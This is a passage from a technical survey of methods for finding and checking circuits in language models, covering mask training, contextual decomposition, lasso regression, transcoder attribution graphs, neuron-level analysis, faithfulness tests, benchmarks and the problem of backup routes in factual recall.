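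Training from 12 random starting points gave circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but with partly different edges. Two circuits typically shared between 50 and 70 per cent of the edges that appeared in either, and somewhat less on the pronoun task. Some edges are probably interchangeable, which fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have more than one sufficient path. An edge that appears in only one run is therefore weak evidence about how the model works. Bhaskar and colleagues also found edges that mattered in the circuit but not in the full model, perhaps because the circuit had lost a backup. They recommend checking any conclusion on the full model.

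None of their tasks was factual recall, where a mask can overfit if the relation has few facts. Training for 3,000 steps of 32 examples on only 20 facts would use each fact 4,800 times. With tens of thousands of gates to adjust, it could easily produce a circuit that works only for those 20 facts. Anyone who trains a mask for a relation should collect as many facts as possible and hold some back for testing.

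Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, train the gates slightly differently. For each edge, they estimate the probability that it belongs in the circuit. On each example, they use these probabilities to set most gates to exactly 0 or 1, leave the others at random values in between, and take gradients only from the gates with in-between values. On the "John and Mary" task, this method found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality had about twice as many edges.

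Training also allows a new kind of ablation. Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that harms predictions least, and learn these constants together with the gates. ACDC and EAP cannot do this, because the best constants change with every candidate circuit. The approach needs no matched prompts, which helps with facts whose subjects differ in length. But on prompts about a single relation, a learned constant could encode that the answer is a language. The search could then leave out the relation heads, as patching between two prompts with the same relation tends to do.

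Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that DiscoGP, a 2025 method, prunes individual weights as well as edges. They object that such methods still need a backward pass at every training step and one trainable number for every possible edge. These requirements are manageable for a graph of heads and MLPs, but not for one with tens of thousands of nodes in each layer.

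### Splitting each activation into two parts

CD-T, or contextual decomposition for transformers, traces influence forward instead of switching anything off. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, write every activation x as

x = β + γ

where β is the part that comes from a chosen source and γ is everything else. If the source is an attention head, β starts as the difference between the head's output on this prompt and its average output on a reference set. The average itself becomes γ. The program then carries both parts through every later operation, using rules which ensure that they still add up to the model's real activation.

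Multiplication by a weight matrix W is simple, since Wx = Wβ + Wγ. If the operation also adds a constant, the two parts share it in proportion to their sizes. Attention is harder because it multiplies a query by a key, and each of these has two parts:

(β_q + γ_q) · (β_k + γ_k) = β_q·β_k + β_q·γ_k + γ_q·β_k + γ_q·γ_k

CD-T credits only the first term to the source and assigns the other three to γ. It treats the product of attention weights and values the same way.

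Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximation. That is true of the total, but the division between β and γ is a convention and can differ from what an ablation would show. Suppose a query is 3, with 2 coming from the source, and a key is 5, with none coming from the source. The attention score is 15, and CD-T attributes none of it to the source, because the source's parts of the query and key multiply to 2 × 0 = 0. Yet removing the source's contribution to the query would lower the score from 15 to 5. CD-T could therefore give too little credit to a head that mainly influences where another head attends, as L7H14 may do in the France example.

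To find a circuit, the program works backwards from the output:

1. Take the output as the first target.
2. For each earlier head, split its activation, carry both parts forward to the target and measure how large β is there. If the target is another head, the measure is the total size of β divided by the total size of γ.
3. Keep the highest-scoring heads, for example the top 5 per cent.
4. Remove any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.
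5. Make the heads found in step 3 the new targets and repeat. Stop when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

One split takes about as much computation as one forward pass and less than three times the memory. The number of splits grows with the number of heads rather than the number of edges. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so a round of the search needs at most 384 splits, while ACDC may have to test 231,877 edges.

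Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on the "John and Mary" and year tasks in GPT-2 small, and on completing Python function descriptions in a four-layer model. On an A100, CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. CD-T recovered the heads in circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand with an average AUC of 0.97. EAP was about as fast but scored slightly lower on the two GPT-2 tasks, and ACDC scored no better than the other methods on any task. CD-T was especially good at finding heads that work against the right answer and heads that act as backups.

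Much of this speedup comes from looking for heads instead of edges. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once would also take only 144 forward passes. CD-T adds an estimate of how much each head contributes to other heads, although it does not distinguish a direct connection from one that passes through several components. It can also treat a head's output at each token position separately, which requires proportionally more splits. On the "John and Mary" task, the best circuit used this finer division and contained 0.4 per cent of the nodes.

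CD-T matched the full model's average performance with fewer heads than EAP needed on all three tasks, though circuits of the same size mapped by hand did better than CD-T's. A circuit can also perform well on average and still make many errors. For the Python task, the CD-T circuit kept 88 per cent of the full model's preference for the right variable name but ranked that name first on only 57 per cent of the prompts. Hsu and colleagues had selected only prompts that the full model got right.

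As with Accelerated Path Patching, the main weakness for factual recall is that the published circuits contain only attention heads. The method can in principle split the output of an MLP too, but Hsu and colleagues leave that to future work. The score also ignores signs, so a high value may mean that a head helps or harms. The user has to decide how many heads to keep in each round.

### Regression on recorded activations

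CircuitLasso, the method of Yin and colleagues, runs the model on a set of prompts, records the activations and tries to predict each one from those earlier in the model. If a few earlier activations predict it well, they become its parents in the graph. The method uses no interventions or gradients.

Let X be a table with one row for each recorded activation and one column for each prompt. The program looks for a matrix A that minimises

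‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second, known as the lasso penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of all entries in A, multiplied by a constant λ that controls how sparse the graph is. It pushes most entries to exactly zero. If A[i, j] is not zero, the graph has an edge from i to j. The program fixes A[i, j] at zero whenever i does not come before j, so the graph cannot contain loops. Unlike training a mask, this problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

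After a single forward pass per prompt, the cost is that of the regression. It grows in proportion to

M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε)

for M prompts, L recorded locations with d numbers each, and a permitted error of ε in the minimum. The regression therefore gets more expensive as the user records more places, while the cost of EAP-IG depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the prompts.

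Yin and colleagues prove that CircuitLasso is faster than EAP-IG when the prompts are long enough. For GPT-2 medium, with one location for each layer's attention and one for each MLP (L = 48), prompts must have at least seven tokens for ε = 0.01 and at least 66 for ε = 0.0001. "The official language of France is" has six, so the proof does not guarantee that CircuitLasso is faster on it, though it may be.

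They tested the method on InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, using 16 synthetic models and one "John and Mary" task. Errors include both missing edges and edges that should not be there. The times are for one A100.

| Method | Mean errors per circuit | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso with nonlinear regression | 2.84 | about 60 s |

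CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and takes a third of the time, but neither is very accurate on the 16 synthetic models. The true circuits in these models have only 3.3 edges on average, so returning no edges would produce 3.3 errors per circuit, compared with about 2.4 for CircuitLasso. On average, CircuitLasso missed 1.9 of the 3.3 true edges and EAP-IG missed 1.65. CircuitLasso's advantage is that it rarely adds false edges, with fewer than one for every two circuits.

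Yin and colleagues say that the method recovers a "dependency skeleton", a map of which components vary together in the model's order of computation, and warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects. In GPT-2 small, for example, they found a connection from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words that end in "-self", probably just because the two concepts often appear together in the sentences they used.

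Such associations are common among facts. A feature for France and one for the French language will both be active on many of the same prompts, whether or not the model uses one to compute the other. The lasso also tends to keep only one of several predictors that carry the same information, so it may keep the wrong one. The program averages activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which removes the distinction between the position of "France" and the last position that defines a mover head. The method is better suited to suggesting connections to ablate than to establishing how a model recalls a fact.

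The case for regression is stronger when the nodes are features, because there are too many features for most other methods to be practical. Yin and colleagues traced connections between 32,768 features per layer in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences. They also report results for models up to Gemma-2-9B, on which CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and an intervention-based method took 908. That experiment only ranked the features at one layer by how well they predicted a person's profession, so it does not show that CircuitLasso can trace a circuit through a model of that size.

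### Graphs of features

A single head or MLP usually does several unrelated jobs, and researchers have long believed that single neurons do too. A sparse autoencoder addresses this with a small separate network that learns to turn an activation vector h into a much longer list of features z, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstruct h from z. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, such as sport or a particular grammatical form.

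The difficulty is the number of possible connections. With 32,768 features at the output of each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, there are about 71 billion pairs of features in different layers. At 0.02 seconds per edge, the fastest average in the earlier comparison of ACDC running times, testing every pair would take 45 years. Restricting the search to features active on one prompt greatly reduces the number of pairs, but the graph for a short prompt can still have millions of edges.

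MLPs cause a second problem. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a typical sparse autoencoder feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. The effect of one feature on another across an MLP therefore depends on everything else in the input. A circuit has to either include a vast number of neurons or describe a connection that holds only for one prompt.

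*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to avoid the first problem. The method places autoencoders throughout the model, estimates each feature's effect with integrated gradients and keeps the features whose effects exceed a threshold. It needs three autoencoders per layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers.

Autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and over many layers the errors would ruin the model's predictions. The method therefore adds an "error node" at each location for whatever the autoencoder missed. This restores the predictions but makes the circuit harder to judge. A poor autoencoder leaves more information in the error nodes, so the circuit may seem to need fewer features when it actually explains less.

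#### Building a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training minimises the difference between the real and imitated outputs, plus a penalty on the number and strength of active features.

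Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then make three changes:

- They add the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation as an error node.
- They fix each head's attention weights at the values from the original model's run on the prompt.
- They do the same with the factors that layer normalisation uses to rescale vectors.

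The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It also has a convenient property: the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activity of s, and w(s → t) is how much t's input rises per unit of that activity, summed over every route that does not pass through another feature. If a feature for France has an activity of 4 and w is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the input of t.

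A backward pass from t, with gradients blocked at the MLPs and the fixed quantities, gives the weight w of every edge into t at once, without any ablation. A graph with 1,000 active features would need about 1,000 backward passes, although it could have half a million edges. Because these routes are linear, the weights are free of EAP's approximation error. Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph.

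Even these graphs are too large to read, so the program prunes them. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then has to group similar features and name them, and a faster algorithm for edges would not shorten that work.

#### What the replacement costs

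Most of the computation goes into training the transcoder, before anyone studies a particular fact. Ameisen and colleagues describe this initial computation as significant. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

With 32,768 features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 medium would have about 10.9 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model. It would need 24 matrices to read from the residual stream and 300 to write to the MLP outputs, because each layer's features can write to their own layer and all later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer would need only 1.6 billion weights but would be somewhat less accurate.

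Researchers can use one transcoder for every prompt and relation, so the average compute per circuit falls as a project maps more circuits. Pre-trained transcoders exist for some models, so researchers can skip the training and compute attribution graphs with the open-source program *circuit-tracer*.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model on text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Without error nodes, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time. Errors in early layers carry over into later ones and can build up. Error nodes correct this on the prompt under study, but the graph doesn't show what produces them, so any path that leads back to one ends there.

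A replacement can match the original's output without using the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit. Because features can write directly to much later layers, the transcoder can turn a multi-step chain into separate one-step connections, and common sparsity penalties favor this. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models. A graph that merges steps could, for example, misrepresent whether a mover head carries a country's name or the finished answer.

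Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what a head carries from "France" to the last position, but not why the head attends to "France". In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after an opening "N". The graph traces the letters D, A and G back to their words but shows hardly any role for "National". They suspect that this word mainly influences where the heads attend.

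The researchers check a graph by changing a feature's activity in the original model and seeing whether later features respond as predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. An attribution graph therefore still depends on interventions, but needs far fewer than an exhaustive search.

### Single neurons instead of features

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the belief that MLP neurons are unreadable. The case for replacing the MLPs depends on that belief. The essay splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI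 found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models. The essay presents its conclusion as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, reach a similar view by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make paths between layers easier to follow.

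Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" to answers about both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron seems to mix religion with computer security if judged by the prompts that activate it, but it contributes the same thing to the answer in both cases. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so recall was spread across many neurons but still interpretable.

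Using neurons instead of features would remove the need to train a transcoder, and there would be no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues note that the other steps of their method also work with MLP neurons. But the graph becomes much larger, because far more neurons than features are active at a time. About a hundred of their features are active at each token position. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so if even a fifth were active, there would be nearly 20,000.

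The number of neurons a model needs is still disputed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse units that a short description can capture. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that their sparsity figures come from one model, and measures how many neurons 23 other models must keep on each token for prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

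These figures are for text in general, and a single fact may depend on far fewer neurons. But being able to interpret neurons does not reduce the number of edges between them, so exhaustive ablation is no more practical. A search at this level would still have to begin with gradients or with the linear weights of an attribution graph.

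## Checking whether a fast method found the right circuit

A gradient method can propose a circuit for a 7-billion-parameter model in minutes, but its scores are estimates, so the circuit may lack edges that the model needs. Checking a proposed circuit takes far less computation than an exact search, because one run can switch off any number of edges at once. A careful researcher would first run the circuit by itself at several sizes, then run the model without it, compare it with random circuits, measure the exact effect of ablating a sample of edges, and repeat the search on new prompts.

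### Running the circuit by itself

Most recent studies measure faithfulness with a normalised score:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the metric, for example how strongly the model prefers "French" to the answer that fits the corrupted prompt. G is the full model, C is the circuit with all edges outside it patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully patched model. The test prompts should differ from those used in the search.

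Comparing methods at a single circuit size can mislead, because one method may score higher with 1 per cent of the edges and lower with 10 per cent. Plotting scores at several sizes reveals such differences and shows where adding edges stops helping. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit does the task better than the full model. Rai and colleagues found a score of 1.25 in Qwen2.5-7B on an entity-binding task, which asks which object is in which box. A score well above 1 often means that the search has removed edges that suppress the right answer.

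Circuits from ACDC need this test too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of unrelated words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. In Pythia-410M, they set the threshold at a KL divergence of about 0.00025, but small losses added up, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold.

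The result also depends on which edges the test leaves in place. A strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. The looser test lets information flow along connections that the search rejected, so only the strict test supports a claim about particular connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

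### Removing the circuit and comparing it with random ones

The second check reverses the first by patching the circuit's edges and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. For the other six, the model got at most one of 225 prompts right.

If the model fails once the circuit is removed, the circuit's edges are necessary as a group, but this test is poor at separating good circuits from bad ones. Wu and Barez found that models did badly after losing any of the circuits they tried, including circuits that did badly by themselves. Removing a few thousand moderately useful edges can ruin an answer even if the circuit omits much of the mechanism. A correct answer after the removal is more informative, because the circuit must have left out another route to that answer.

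For the third check, Bayat Makou and colleagues drew 100 random circuits of equal size for each circuit they had found, and each found circuit scored better than all 100. This test is easy to pass, as it was for the circuits of Yao and colleagues. A harder test is to replace, say, 30 per cent of the circuit's edges with unused edges between the same layers. If the score hardly changes, the replaced edges probably contributed little.

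Comparing a method's circuits with random ones is most useful when random circuits score above zero. On multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez's random circuits averaged between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so without the comparison a score of 0.15 might have looked like partial success. EAP-IG's circuits for astronomy questions beat random ones only once they included about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B's graph.

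### Ablating a sample of edges

Exact ablation of a sample of 300 edges takes about 300 forward passes, or a few minutes in a small model. The sample should include the highest-scoring edges, to show whether the method overestimates their effects, and edges just above and below the cut-off, to show whether the ranking is reliable there. It should also include some rejected edges chosen at random.

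The rejected edges are the hardest to check. If a researcher tests 300 randomly chosen rejected edges and none has an effect above the threshold, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all rejected edges do. But GPT-2 medium has about 230,000 edges, so 1 per cent is 2,300, four times as many as in the largest circuit that Yao and colleagues reported. Kramár and colleagues test edges in groups, which covers more edges per run and can give a tighter limit, although opposite effects within a group may cancel out.

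### Repeating the search on new prompts

A circuit should not depend on which examples the researcher used. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an exact search, ACDC, on three fresh samples of the same kind of prompt and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. In the smallest model, two circuits shared an average of 79% of the edges that appeared in either, but in the largest, Pythia-1.4B, they shared only 39%.

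The researchers also varied how common the words in the prompts were. Circuits for rare and common words looked different but mostly worked on each other's prompts, so their differences were weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Edges found for only one frequency range helped the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own, and only 1 to 2 per cent of these edges turned up in all three runs. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

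A different list of edges is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is a better check. Keeping only the edges that most runs select also helps, and in this study it raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a faithful circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG in Llama-3.1-8B on an even mix of addition problems and entity-binding prompts. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found on the mix scored 0.92 and 0.70, and a reader could not tell from those scores that it combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28 per cent appeared in the separate circuits for both tasks, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit. A circuit for a whole relation could also combine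 several mechanisms, which is another reason to search groups of facts separately and test each group's circuit on the other groups.

Small drops in these tests may be due to chance. To set a cut-off, Rai and colleagues resampled each test set twice, compared the two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. They ignored any drop smaller than the 95th percentile of these differences. The median cut-off was 5.6 percentage points with 200 test prompts. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a relation with 20 test facts would need a drop of about 18 points.

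### What the benchmarks found

These checks are hard to compare across studies that use different models and prompts. In 2025 Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to provide a common set of both. Its circuit track uses the "John and Mary" task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, and MIB plots their faithfulness against size. It reports the area under this curve, which is larger when the circuits do the task well. It also reports the average distance between the curve and 1, which increases when a circuit does either better or worse than the full model.

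EAP-IG had the best average results in the original MIB comparison, and other gradient methods were competitive. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, then based a shared task on MIB. Entrants improved on the original results mainly by combining methods and stabilising edge scores. One team averaged scores from several methods and used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for training a mask.

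MIB's exam questions test factual recall less than they appear to. Wu and Barez point out that its corrupted multiple-choice prompts change the labels of the options, for instance from letters to numbers. The original and corrupted prompts contain the same facts, so the resulting circuits mainly match labels to options. Wu and Barez instead replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options alone, so their circuits have to include whatever connects the question to the right option.

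The true circuits in MIB's real models are unknown, and its faithfulness scores don't reveal them. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. They trained each model to compute its answer through a chosen circuit and to keep all other components from affecting the output. In the tests by Yin and colleagues described earlier, EAP-IG missed about half of the true edges in 16 such models. A method can therefore rank high on MIB and still miss many edges.

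InterpBench's training method discourages backup routes outside the chosen circuit, but ordinary language models have many. A method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still fail when two components can do the same job.

### Where exact and approximate methods agree

Rai and colleagues repeated their mixture experiment on GPT-2 small with direct ablation of all 32,491 edges. They used the "John and Mary" task and a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of names. Each circuit kept 5 per cent of the edges:

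| Prompts used in the search | Method | Faithfulness, "John and Mary" | Faithfulness, repeated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | Direct ablation | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| "John and Mary" | EAP-IG | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeated sequence | Direct ablation | −0.15 | 0.56 |
| Repeated sequence | EAP-IG | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | Direct ablation | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Half of each | EAP-IG | 0.63 | 0.63 |

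Direct ablation and EAP-IG both produced circuits that worked on their own task but poorly on the other, and a mixed circuit that worked on both tasks. Their scores are not directly comparable because direct ablation used 200 prompts and EAP-IG used 600. The comparison also covers only one pair of tasks in one small model. Still, the agreement between the methods shows that the pattern did not come from errors in the gradients.

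Two methods can support the same conclusion even if they select different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC circuits with those from EAP and EAP-IG and found overlaps from 0.28 to 0.60. Some of that disagreement would exist even without approximation error, since two ACDC runs on the larger models overlapped by less than 0.5.

Gradients did much worse in their comparison of accuracy. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2 to 15 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that ranking edges independently can select pieces that do not connect. This may not be the whole reason, because Wu and Barez found that, on three tasks in GPT-2 small, simple ranking did about as well as Hanna and colleagues' procedure for keeping the circuit connected. Another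 possible reason is that the copying task has many interchangeable routes, which independent scores tend to undervalue.

A gradient method also failed on a simple programming task. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with up to 7 billion parameters choose the right number of closing brackets. Edge attribution patching did not yield reasonably faithful circuits in a preliminary trial, so they used activation patching instead. To limit the computation, they patched only attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit.

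This is evidence that gradients can fail, but we can't tell how badly, because the study reports no scores for the gradient circuits. Patching did not always find a small circuit either. The researchers counted a head separately at each token position and required a faithfulness of 0.9. GPT-2 small needed one head to close one bracket and 1,264 to close three. GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 to close two. Some behaviour may be spread over too many components for any method to find a small circuit.

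### Circuits for a single prompt

A circuit for one prompt is harder to find and to check than a circuit for a relation, because random errors in the scores cannot average out over many examples. Wu and Barez found that in GPT-2 small, 1,000 edges recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance on the whole "John and Mary" dataset, but less than half on an average single prompt.

The usual faithfulness score also becomes unstable. Its denominator is the difference between the model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts. Over a dataset, this difference is usually large and positive, but on a single prompt it can be close to zero or negative. Wu and Barez give three examples from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones:

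| Edges in circuit | Model, clean prompt | Model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the model slightly prefers the wrong options, while the circuit prefers the right one. The usual score, 2.15, looks excellent even though the circuit does not reproduce the model's choice.

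The bounded score, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), measures only how far the circuit is from the model:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

NDF is 1 when the circuit and the full model perform equally well, and it falls equally whether the circuit does better or worse than the model. It never drops below 0, which makes the average more stable but also explains why random circuits do not average zero. Lucky matches raise the average, while very bad misses cannot lower it more than ordinary ones. Because NDF does not show whether a circuit did better or worse than the model, the raw metric is worth reporting beside it.

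Wu and Barez noticed that a search on a paraphrase sometimes found a faithful circuit for the original question when a search on the question itself had failed. Their best-of-N method uses this:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score all edges with EAP-IG on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

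On MMLU questions in Llama-3.2-1B, this gave an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the graph. Wu and Barez describe this score as recovering about 60 per cent of the model's performance. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed 200,000 edges to match it. Neither averaging the ten sets of scores nor increasing the number of gradient steps to 1,000 helped. On astronomy questions, the full method took 132 seconds per question, compared with 9.5 seconds for EAP-IG alone. In Llama-3-8B, 5,000 edges were 0.3 per cent of the graph and gave an average NDF of 0.4.

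Best-of-N uses the same score to choose the winning circuit and to evaluate it. The best of ten noisy results will look better than a typical one even if all ten circuits are equally good. In Wu and Barez's control, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone cannot explain 0.6. However, adding random noise to the original scores and choosing the best result also produced some small, faithful circuits for astronomy questions, so selection probably accounts for part of the gain.

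Tests that measure something other than NDF are more persuasive. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured "he" or "she". For each prompt, they compared ten circuits and switched off gender-related features in the ones with the highest and lowest NDF. The bias started at 0.54 and fell by an average of 0.063 with the highest-NDF circuit and 0.011 with the lowest. Circuits with higher NDF were more useful for changing the model, although even the best ones removed only a small part of the bias.

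### Why exact ablation can miss half of the answer

Exact ablation correctly measures what happens when one edge disappears, but that may be the wrong question if the model has a backup. Suppose two attention heads each carry "French" to the same MLP, and either is enough. Each head sends a value of 1, and the MLP's output is the smaller of 1 and their sum:

| First head | Second head | Sum | Output |
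|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 2 | 1 |
| Removed | Present | 1 | 1 |
| Present | Removed | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example about France, a method that scores each edge separately wrongly drops both heads, even when every measurement is exact. EAP also drops both, because the output is flat when the sum is 2. ACDC keeps whichever head it tests second.

ACDC's circuit works, but it includes only one of the model's two routes to the answer. If the researcher later ablates the head ACDC kept in the full model to confirm its importance, the answer will not change, because the other route still produces it.

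Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built this case into a one-layer transformer and got the same results. ACDC found one of the two heads, and EAP found neither. Edge Pruning, which trains a mask, also found only one, because its sparsity penalty discourages keeping a redundant head.

EAP-IG should do better here, although Chen and colleagues tested only plain EAP. EAP-IG reduces both heads' values together as it moves toward the corrupted prompt. The output stays flat until their sum reaches 1 and then falls, so the average slope is one half and each head gets a score of −0.5. A real model may not follow such a simple path, but this could be one reason EAP-IG often finds more faithful circuits than EAP.

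Chen and colleagues also measured pairs of edges in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. They call two edges an OR gate if either is enough and an AND gate if both are necessary. In an ADDER gate, each edge makes its own contribution. The numbers are the pair's effect on the output in KL divergence:

| Type of pair | Both kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
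| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.00 |

The edges in OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, which is consistent with those heads backing each other up. AND gates usually joined different functions. In the France example, MLP17 may work like an AND gate because it combines the relation "language" with information about the country.

The remedy is to search in both directions. An ordinary search starts with the clean run and corrupts one edge at a time, while the reverse search starts with the corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. Restoring either of the two French heads brings the answer back, so both receive a full score. However, the reverse search can miss AND gates, because restoring only half of one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches, which at most doubles the computation. Their combined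 circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, but removing them damaged the model more. The improvement was largest for EAP. They acknowledge that two searches still cannot identify every kind of interaction, such as the exclusive or that made the greedy search go wrong in Hadad and colleagues' example.

Backups appear to be common in factual recall. Hochman and colleagues found an alternative set of sufficient layers for 80 per cent of the facts they tested in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 83 per cent in Qwen3 8B. For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of another still gave the right answer. Their search did not try every combination, so there may be more alternatives. They do not know whether the model uses these alternatives without intervention. Even so, an ACDC circuit for a fact is best understood as one path that works, not a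 complete account of how the model recalls the fact. It may also lack heads that work against the right answer, which Conmy and colleagues recovered only at very small thresholds.

The result of this check also depends on the values that replace the missing edges. In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues did well when the other edges carried values from a corrupted prompt. With average values, accuracy ranged from 14 to 68 per cent, and with zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance.

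Hochman and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they stopped feeding the skipped layers information about the wrong person, the alternative paths in LLaMA stayed about nine layers long but ended at layer 18 on average instead of layer 14. The amount of processing seemed to depend on the fact, but where it happened depended partly on how the experiment was run.

A knowledge circuit can therefore pass one test and fail another without being wrong. For example, a search that patches between two prompts about mother tongues may leave out the relation heads, and the resulting circuit could then fail a zero-ablation test.

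## Planning a run: software, memory and a worked budget

With one 80 GB GPU, a researcher can search for a relation's circuit in a 7-billion-parameter model and run the main checks in about an hour. Preparing the prompts and getting the software to work may well take longer.

### Choosing the software

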